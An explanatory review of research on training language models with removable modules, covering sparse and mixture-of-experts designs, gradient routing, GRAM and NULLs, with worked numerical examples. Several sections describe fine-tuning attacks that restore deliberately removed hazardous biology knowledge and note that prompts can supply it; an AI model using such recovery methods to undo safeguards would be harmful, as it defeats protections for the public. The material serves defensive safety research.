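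Modules that look separate on a diagram do not always have separate jobs. One network was trained to add numbers modulo 59, where the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. The trained network had three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, so we could not remove one and lose only part of the task. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority decision. But a three-way vote usually gives the same result without one of the voters, so these modules seem to depend on one another more than the comparison suggests.

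The modules also depend on the starting weights. When Liu and colleagues changed these weights by random amounts of around a millionth, the wiring between the last hidden layer and the output was quite different after training. Other random starting weights produced different numbers of modules, usually an odd number.

All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop within two hours, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether BIMT would work on large language models. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, and added methods for extracting the modules and working out what they do.

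### Separate groups without separate jobs

A penalty can also act on groups of neurons instead of distances. Filan and colleagues made small MLPs more clustered, with little loss of accuracy, both by using such a penalty and by starting from clustered weights. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that such groups learned different, smaller circuits for different image classes. Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025, noting that some of the interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well".

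The corrected account is less favourable. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define the clusterability of a weight matrix as the share of its total squared weight that stays inside groups:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

In the four-neuron network, grouping A with C and B with D gives *C* = 32/34, or 0.94. With random weights, two equal groups would give about 0.5. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.6, even after a clustering algorithm had searched for good groups.

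To raise the score, training minimises the usual loss minus λ*C*. Golechha and colleagues divided each layer's neurons into four equal groups before training. They assigned the neurons arbitrarily, since training could then arrange the functions to fit the groups.

They tested the groups in an image classifier with only one switched on, then with only one switched off. Some groups could recognise a class by themselves, and one was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But groups in a classifier trained without the penalty also specialised in classes. The evidence for a benefit was even weaker in language models. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma on chemistry questions, its groups hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the penalty, and the modular version performed worse. For about 80 per cent of the test examples, no single group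 in a modular GPT-2 was enough for a correct prediction.

The penalty made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that did not contribute to recognising it. The remaining circuits were on average 61 per cent larger in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty acted directly on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights. Removing those connections could not account for the difference, so training must have reorganised much of the rest of the network.

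Béna and Goodman found that sparse wiring between groups mostly does not make the groups specialise, and these results suggest that this remains true when training rewards the separation. Another possible reason for the lack of specialisation in the language models is that the penalty covered only the MLP matrices, so attention could still combine information from every group.

Strict separation also reduces the room for superposition. If the number of nearly perpendicular directions doubled with every five neurons added to a layer, a layer of 100 neurons would have room for about a million directions. Splitting it into four groups of 25, with each feature confined to one group, would leave room for 32 directions per group, or 128 in total. Golechha and colleagues consider this an advantage because there are fewer features to search for, but it could be a serious disadvantage for a large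 model that relies on superposition to store knowledge.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Researchers at OpenAI did not define groups at all. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the total number of connections and left training to decide where to put them. Their models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code by repeating three steps:

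1. Compute the gradient for every weight and update the weights as usual.
2. In each matrix, keep the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set all the others to zero.
3. Slightly reduce the number of weights to keep next time, until it reaches the target.

In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Weights set to zero still receive updates, and can become nonzero again if an update makes them large enough. Training also allows only about one in four activations to be nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

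Gao and colleagues compared these models with dense ones, in which nearly all the weights are in use. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. To find it, they learned a mask that determined which neurons and similar units to keep, and froze every deleted unit at its average activation.

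Circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. They were also necessary, since deleting a circuit's few units from the full model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

### Two circuits, and a prediction that came true

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. About nine layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive signal makes a double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single mark more likely.

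In a harder task, the model had to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested inside another. Gao and colleagues found that an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. They predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the list grows. If two tokens out of 10 are open brackets, the average is 0.2, but if the list grows to 40 tokens, it falls to 0.05. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it correctly predicted a mistake that the model wasn't trained to make.

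Gao and colleagues chose these favourable examples because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. In other circuits, especially for more complex tasks, a concept was often spread over several units that also had other functions. The test also resembles the lenient masks that made VPD's circuits look smaller than they were, because it freezes every unit outside the circuit at its average at the same time. Gao and colleagues tested the dense models the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the true circuits may be larger in both kinds of model. They accept that freezing units at their average is not a perfect check.

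Training also doesn't supply a list of modules. A person had to define each task before the search could find its circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task, since its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, and the researchers think it would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

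Weight-sparse transformers may offer another starting point that doesn't require a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. A module is much larger than a single weight, though, so someone would still need to work out which weights belong together.

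### What the sparsity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better engineering might reduce some of this waste. For example, many neurons stop responding during training, and the program computes gradients even for weights that are zero. But Gao and colleagues do not expect scattered weights ever to be as efficient as dense matrices, and they consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way.

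When Gao and colleagues made a model wider without increasing the number of nonzero weights, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. Allowing more nonzero weights at the same width improves predictions but makes circuits larger. Widening a model therefore eases the trade-off, but they had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A weight-sparse model might instead help researchers interpret a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of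 code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Sending a token to two of four experts

A mixture of experts saves computing power by leaving most of the network idle for each token. It replaces an MLP block with several smaller ones, the experts, and a router that chooses among them. The router is a small set of weights that gives each expert a score based on the token's activations. A function called softmax turns the scores *r<sub>i</sub>* into probabilities:

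$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose there are four experts and the router may choose two. For the token "acid", it produces the following scores:

| Expert | Score | Probability | Runs on this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.644 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.237 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.087 | No |
| 4 | −1 | 0.032 | No |

The block's output is 0.644 times expert 1's output plus 0.237 times expert 2's. If these experts produce 10 and −2 at some position, the result there is 6.44 − 0.47, or about 5.97. The block doesn't run experts 3 and 4. Training adjusts the router and the chosen experts together, so an expert that is already useful for "acid" is trained more on similar tokens, without anyone having to label the token as chemistry.

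This reinforcement can go too far, with a few experts receiving nearly all the tokens while the rest learn little. Most training programs therefore add a load-balancing loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the usual form:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{balance}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i$$

For *n* experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is that expert's average probability.

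Suppose that experts 1 and 2 have begun to specialise in chemistry, and a batch contains only a chemistry article. If every token has the probabilities in the table, *f* is 1 for experts 1 and 2 and 0 for the others, so the loss is 4 × (0.644 + 0.237) = 3.52. If tokens and probabilities were spread evenly across the four experts, the loss would be 2. The balancing loss therefore pushes chemistry tokens towards all four experts, but specialisation by subject requires sending them to only two.

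A more varied batch removes the conflict. If half the tokens come from the chemistry article and half from a French novel that uses experts 3 and 4 in the same way, each expert receives half the tokens. The loss is then 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, although each subject still has its own pair of experts. In practice, however, training programs often calculate the loss over only a few documents, because this requires less communication between processors. Even in a varied batch, a pair of experts reserved for a rare subject would receive too few tokens to keep the balancing loss low.

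### Prepositions instead of physics

Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to train experts that each handle a single concept. According to Golechha and colleagues, the network learns during training to send different types of input to particular experts, without a person assigning the tasks.

Experts in standard mixtures specialise, though not necessarily by subject. Wang and colleagues grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by how a standard model routed them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A medical document contains all of these, so its tokens went to many different experts.

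*Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, cites work by the developers of OLMoE, an openly available mixture-of-experts model, as evidence of strong specialisation, with some experts concentrating on particular abilities or parts of the training data. Wang and colleagues, however, cite the same work as evidence of specialisation in surface patterns. Both could be right, because an expert can handle a narrow range of tokens without covering a subject. Wang and colleagues also mention research suggesting that apparent specialisation mostly reflects the geometry of the activations, which need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

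Toy models support the idea that experts can divide up features without labels. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), experts that stored more features without mixing them with others received fewer tokens. With one exception, they were also much more likely to be chosen when their own features were present. These networks had only ten experts and used artificial features, so the result is weak evidence of which features a language model's experts would divide between them.

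### One pool of experts for each document

EMO, the mixture-of-experts model that Wang and colleagues built, restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, which encourages the experts to specialise by subject. To choose each document's pool, the training program averages the router's probabilities over the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages.

For example, suppose the averages for four experts are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool has room for three, so expert 4 is unavailable. A token with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would normally use experts 1 and 4, but now it uses experts 1 and 3. The program divides the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.7, which gives 0.57 for expert 1 and 0.29 for expert 3.

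The method doesn't need documents labeled by subject, but it does need to know where each one begins and ends, and it relies on most documents keeping to one subject. Wang and colleagues calculated the balancing loss over many documents at once, for the reason shown in the chemistry and French example. Training was unstable when they calculated it over the usual small batches. They also chose a new pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with any other.

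EMO has 128 experts in each block, one of which is always active, and uses eight for each token. About a billion of its 14 billion weights are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard mixture of the same design on a trillion tokens. For each subject they tested, they then removed most of the experts, keeping those that the router favoured on a few examples from that subject, and tested what remained.

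| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, standard mixture | Drop in accuracy, EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | About 10 points | About 1 point |
| 12.5 per cent | About 15 points | About 3 points |

The standard mixture's losses are severe. The full model scored 42.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so losing 10 percentage points would remove more than half of the model's gain over guessing. A more elaborate way of choosing experts helped the standard mixture only when it kept a large share of them. ModuleFormer, an earlier attempt at a divisible mixture, did no better than a standard one when Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it.

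EMO's experts also match recognisable subjects more closely. Its tokens formed groups such as health, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and books. Wang and colleagues compared how 24 kinds of web page used the experts, and most pairs of kinds had a similarity above 0.6 in the standard mixture and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearest in later layers, and early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

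### Does the division cost more at scale?

A mixture of experts has a big advantage over a weight-sparse transformer because dividing the network this way improves performance for a given amount of computing. After 130 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues' standard mixture scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, compared with 33.0 per cent for a dense model with the same number of active weights. The performance lost by using EMO is therefore the difference between its score and the standard mixture's.

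| Test | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 51.0 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 37.5 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 15.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5.2 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

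Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard mixture, and its scores are close, but they were lower on four of the five rows at both stages of training. The average gap was 0.7 points after 130 billion tokens and 1.0 after a trillion, so there is no sign that longer training closes it. These figures also don't show what would happen in a larger model, and 14 billion weights is small compared with mixtures that have hundreds of billions.

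Further training may add some of this division to an existing model. Wang and colleagues continued training a standard mixture with the document rule and saw signs of modularity, but training with the rule from the start worked better. They also fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts separately and put it back into EMO. The full model improved, but did not perform as well as the subset alone.

They suggest that operators could one day switch off the experts for gambling or for dangerous biomedical knowledge, but they did not test selective removal. Their tests show that a small subset of experts is nearly enough to handle a subject. The rest of the model might still know a good deal about the subject if that subset were deleted. Training drew pool sizes at random between 8 and 127, so the average document had access to about 68 experts, and the model could have stored what it learned from that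 document in many experts outside the best quarter.

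## Can chosen knowledge be trained into a removable module?

Training can put most of the knowledge from labelled text into a removable module, at least in models with up to 5 billion weights. With the module removed, the model is much like one that never saw the text. Unlike EMO, this kind of training uses subject labels to decide where the knowledge goes, so someone has to choose the subjects in advance. General knowledge that also helps with a restricted subject stays in the model.

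### One training step, with and without a label

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed how the training program calculates the gradient at each step, without changing how the model makes its predictions. Gradient routing controls which weights may learn from which training data, by multiplying parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the example. For a quantity *v* inside the network, the routed gradient is

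$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where *L* is the loss and the sum covers every quantity *u* that the network computes directly from *v*. If every α is 1, this is the ordinary gradient. Setting an α to 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection but doesn't affect the prediction.

Suppose a tiny model's output is the sum of a general weight *g* and a module weight *m*, and the correct output on virology text is 8. Both weights start at 0, and each training step moves a weight by a quarter of the remaining error.

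- On a labelled virology example, the output is 0 and the error is 8. The program adds 2 to *m* and leaves *g* at 0. After several more labelled examples, *m* has reached about 6.
- On an unlabelled virology example, the program doesn't know which weights should learn, so it updates both. The output is already 6, so the error is only 2, and each weight gains 0.5. With more unlabelled examples, *g* settles at 1 and *m* at 7.

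Deleting the module now leaves 1 of the 8. With data filtering that missed the same unlabelled examples, the general weight would have learned from them alone and reached the full 8.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples creates features in the module. These features also respond to related unlabelled text, so the general weights have little left to learn from it. Absorption therefore requires the module to be switched on when the model processes unlabelled text.

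Training a module to hold one chosen word can also bring in related words. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning signal for the word "California" through a single dimension of the activations in 13 layers. After training, the words most aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

Cloud and colleagues mainly tested removal on a small model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons to some layers and routed selected words in the labelled stories to them. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the rest of the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some labels were missing, this removed more knowledge than filtering the labelled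 stories out of the training data, even after fine-tuning on 64 of the unwanted stories. When the labels were complete, filtering made the knowledge hardest to restore by fine-tuning. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, especially when more text was routed.

A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, had a similar problem. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on general educational text, so the deletion was not selective. Hazardous biology was affected more than general text only after the model was briefly retrained on general text to repair it and fine-tuned on two hazardous examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology, compared with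 0.03 on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement lowered the 0.18 only to 0.17, which suggests that the neurons had held more than those words.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage to the rest of the model. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every block as the module. It treats three kinds of text differently:

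| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | The module |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as ordinary | All except the module | All except the module |

The method in the last row trains the model to work without the module, so deleting the module does less harm. The 2024 method blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons. This distorted the learning signal for earlier layers and still let unwanted text change some of the weights the method was meant to protect. Selective masking calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for the protected weights.

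Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the module, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text had, in effect, leaked into the remaining weights. By the same measure, filtering leaks 100 per cent of any Spanish text it misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

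The method left the model worse at English than a model trained on filtered data. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was roughly what the filtered-data model had reached after 80 per cent of its training.

This experiment also provided more direct evidence of absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured the updates that unlabelled text would cause and found that Spanish text would change the module proportionally more than the other weights. But Spanish and English text would change the other weights by nearly the same amount. The size of the updates alone therefore can't explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

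In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out articles classified as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Some articles in other categories contain biology, so filtering out whole articles by category misses part of it even when the labels are correct. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better than the strictly filtered one at the neighbouring subjects. Its loss on general topics rose by about as much as if it had been trained with 5 per cent less compute.

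They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything.

| How they removed biology | Steps to recover it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which corrupts a finished model's representations of unwanted text | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
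| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The difference from RMU is large, but the small advantage over the weak filter may only reflect the masked model's poorer general performance. Shilov and colleagues also tested a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the masked model's general loss. Its recovery curve and the masked model's converged in the later stages.

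### How GRAM divides a layer

A model trained this way has one module and two versions, with and without it. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several modules that an operator can switch on separately. In gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the subject of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, every layer has a large core MLP and a small extra MLP for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever ones are on:

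$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is always 1. Each other *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that at some position the core produces 5, the virology module produces 2 and the cybersecurity module produces −1. The output is then 7 with only the virology module added and 6 with both added. Labels determine which modules take part during training and the operator decides afterwards, so there is no learned router.

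The training program handles two kinds of batch:

- On general text, the core always predicts and learns. With probability *p*<sub>cr</sub>, the program also switches on one module at random, and that module learns too.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module predict together. The module always learns, but the core and the other shared weights, such as those for attention, learn only with probability *p*<sub>as</sub>.

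Some restricted text therefore still updates the shared weights. In the main experiment *p*<sub>as</sub> was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches updated them. This lets the shared weights learn what virology has in common with other subjects, but some knowledge of virology may remain in them after the module is removed.

### Turning a loss into a compute ratio

The GRAM researchers report their results as compute ratios, because the same rise in loss can be minor in one subject and serious in another. They fit a curve to the loss of a baseline model during its training on all the data:

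$$L(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and *A*, *s*<sub>0</sub> and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. If *A* is 10, *s*<sub>0</sub> is 0 and α is 0.125, the baseline's loss is 3.45 after 5,000 steps and 3.16 after the full 10,000. A model with its virology module off and a loss of 3.45 then has a compute ratio of 5,000/10,000, or 50 per cent. A good result is near 100 per cent for subjects that the operator keeps and as low as possible for the rest. The ratio exceeds 100 per cent if the model's loss is lower than the baseline's final loss.

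The researchers varied both probabilities in a small model trained on stories. With *p*<sub>cr</sub> held at 0.5, raising *p*<sub>as</sub> helped every subject, including those meant to be removed. The table gives compute ratios as percentages.

| *p*<sub>as</sub> | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 88 | 69 | 78 |
| 1 | 97 | 104 | 89 | 97 |

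The other probability, *p*<sub>cr</sub>, affects how well the core works with modules switched on or off. When it was 0, no module trained on general stories, and switching one on lowered the score on those stories from 98 to 87 per cent. When it was 1, the core always trained with a module on, and it scored only 79 per cent with all modules off. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the score was about 93 per cent whether or not a module was on.

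### Aliens and deadlines

In the first full experiment, a model with 26 million weights learned from 2 million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. Given the start of a story about a boy who wakes to a whirring sound outside his home, the model wrote about a small alien when the alien module was on and about robots in the fields when it was off.

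The researchers compared GRAM with five alternatives. Filtering trained a separate model for each configuration. LoRA trained a model on general stories only, then added one small adapter per topic. Full fine-tuning did the same but used a complete copy of the model in place of each adapter. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. DEMix gave each topic its own expert, with no shared core MLP.

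| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94 | 95 | 77 | 86 |
| Filtering | 96 | 96 | 78 | 87 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 84 | 93 | 69 | 77 |
| Full fine-tuning of a filtered model | 87 | 103 | 72 | 81 |
| MaxEnt | 96 | 93 | 84 | 98 |
| DEMix | 25 | 18 | 26 | 30 |

GRAM and filtering give nearly the same results here. A score of 78 per cent is high for topics that the filtered models never saw, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens, such as grammar and the way stories unfold, is also in stories about other things. Removing a topic can only take away knowledge specific to it, and simple stories contain little of that knowledge.

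The researchers also increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, while keeping these topics' combined share of the training text at 20 per cent. Performance on general stories and kept topics stayed at around 90 per cent. Scores for removed topics rose modestly but stayed between about 65 and 74 per cent, and fine-tuning raised them to between 71 and 84 per cent.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

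The second experiment used a model with 800 million weights and real text. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four specialist subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens. The general data included papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so that a module couldn't look useful just by learning how papers are laid out.

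GRAM and LoRA both scored close to filtering on general text and on the removed subjects, and slightly better than filtering on the kept ones. Filtering needed five times the training budget of either method. MaxEnt initially seemed to remove the subjects, but fine-tuning mostly restored them. GRAM probably did well on kept subjects partly because its training sampled specialist text at three or four times that text's share of the data. The researchers oversampled it partly to offset a flaw in how their program combined gradients from different kinds of batch.

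They also looked at the loss on individual words in a few sentences chosen as illustrations. Removing the virology module raised the loss mainly on terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly affected ordinary words. This fits the idea that the module holds specialist knowledge, though hand-picked sentences can't show how general the pattern is.

### Where LoRA ties and where it falls behind

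LoRA is the more demanding comparison, since it is a familiar method and its base model never sees the restricted text. With complete labels and one subject switched on at a time, it did as well as GRAM on the four specialist subjects. The researchers also built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and trained small MLPs with the LoRA training procedure. The results depended on the training procedure, and the architecture made little difference.

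LoRA did worse on general stories in the first experiment, at 84 per cent compared with GRAM's 94. On the specialist subjects, it fell behind in two situations, one of which was combining subjects. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category, while doing the same with GRAM's modules left performance on virology unchanged, even though training had never used more than one module at a time. Four modules that combine freely give 16 configurations from one training run, where filtering would need 16 runs.

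To test the other situation, missing labels, the researchers removed half of the labels from the data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, whereas GRAM trained on it with the core and every module switched on. With all restricted subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the other two methods, and it lost about 3 percentage points on general text.

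This is the best evidence for using GRAM, because nobody can label a large training set perfectly. However, the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half was representative of the unlabelled half. A real classifier makes systematic errors. For example, it might recognise journal articles on virology but miss the same information in forum posts, which may weaken absorption. The researchers list such errors as an open question in their summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

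The test may also have been easy for LoRA, because the specialist text made up only 1 per cent of the data and small adapters may lack the capacity to learn from much more.

### Does the separation grow with the model?

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for larger models. They kept virology and removed the other specialist subjects. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model's progress on any subject is mostly progress in general language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while a large model learns more that is specific to the subject.

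Larger models were still better than smaller ones at predicting the restricted text, even though the compute ratio fell, since the ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Each of the two largest sizes was run only once. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unusually well on virology because the researchers had fixed the flaw in their program without reducing the extra training that compensated for it.

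Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack used the same 512 passages per subject, about 0.5 million tokens, at every model size. That was more than a fifth of a subject's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2 per cent for the largest. Shilov and colleagues' attack used about 0.5 million biology tokens every two steps and needed 350 steps to recover biology fully. The GRAM researchers trained on their sample for up to 200 passes, but they describe the test as a model of a limited adversary. With enough data and computing power, an attacker should be able to teach at least part of a subject even to a model that never saw it.

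### One expert for each domain or owner

Gururangan and colleagues developed DEMix in 2021, before gradient routing. It replaces each MLP block with a set of equal-sized experts, one per domain, and uses only the matching expert on labelled text. Disabling an expert approximates removing the model's knowledge of that domain. In the story experiment, DEMix performed poorly even on topics it was supposed to keep, because the expert for each small topic had to learn basic language from a few stories.

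DEMix also doesn't benefit from absorption. Cloud and colleagues trained one expert on the labelled forest stories and another on everything else, including the unlabelled forest stories. When labels were incomplete, deleting the forest expert improved the model on forest stories, because the other expert had seen more text and had also learned about forests.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, kept a shared base and used separate experts for a different purpose. They wanted organisations to contribute to a model without handing over their data:

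1. Train a model on public text and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second set of MLP blocks, starting as duplicates of the public ones, and trains only these on private data. The public blocks and the attention weights stay fixed.
3. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router which tokens suit the new expert.
4. Combine all the experts and their lists into one mixture of experts, with no further training required.

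Because every expert is trained alongside the same fixed public model, the experts can also work with one another. Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion weights and seven specialised datasets, some of them public text standing in for private data. On 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41 per cent in relative terms and beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1 per cent.

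FlexOlmo offers a stricter guarantee than GRAM. Private data never change any weights outside the owner's expert and its routing list, so deleting both removes all of the data's influence. This does not guarantee that the model loses the facts in those data. If the public text covers the same chemistry as a private archive, the model will retain that chemistry after the owner withdraws. The isolation also prevents one owner's data from improving the shared weights, whereas GRAM allows this to a controlled degree.

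### Six million articles

A separate expert for every document would be impractical, so *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses overlapping sets of neurons instead. The method, NULLs, appeared at about the same time as GRAM, whose developers mention it as a similar approach. The largest test of NULLs used a model with a billion weights and treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as separately removable.

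Every layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and 8,000 others called sinks. Each article's title determines a random selection of 100 sinks, which the model uses whenever it trains on that article. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, and each sink is active for about 75,000 articles.

NULLs lets all gradients reach the shared neurons, but Ghosal and colleagues argue that a fact found in only one article still ends up in that article's sinks. Updates from every other article disturb the shared neurons, while only a small fraction of articles disturb a given sink, so the sinks learn the fact first. The error on that fact then disappears, and any trace of it in the shared neurons fades. Facts that appear in many articles stay in the shared neurons because those articles keep reinforcing them.

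To simulate deletion, Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model lost facts that only the deleted article contained, but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere or that it could infer. These results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods applied after training damaged related facts about as fast as the targeted ones. In a test on the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning reversed the unlearning from one of these methods within 10 steps, whereas NULLs relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. On four general tests, NULLs averaged 56.0 per cent and a standard transformer averaged 55.5 per cent.

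These results depend on choosing the right sinks for each question, which the researchers supplied in the tests. A deployed model would have to identify the article each question is about, because it can't recall many facts without that article's sinks. Switching to another article's sinks also leaves the original article's knowledge in the weights. Setting the original article's sinks to zero would remove that knowledge permanently, but would take a few neurons away from millions of other articles. Ghosal and colleagues did not report testing this.

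### Knowledge on both sides of the line

All these methods require someone to decide before training what an operator might later want to remove. Ghosal and colleagues regard requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem, and a GRAM model with a virology module has no corresponding way to remove toxicology. Labelling is also difficult. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98 per cent of the target text, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering would discard the harmless documents, whereas a module would keep their content available to users with access.

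More accurate labels wouldn't solve the problem of shared knowledge. The biology that explains how a vaccine works also helps to explain how a virus spreads. Keeping it in the core lets someone without access to the virology module reason from it, while moving it into the module also takes it away from a medical student who lacks access. Anthropic accepts in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can at least draw a narrower boundary than filtering. Raising *p*<sub>as</sub> improves kept and removed subjects together, so the choice of its value doesn't settle where the boundary should be.

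Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to share this vulnerability with models trained on filtered data, and they present removal as one layer of protection among several.

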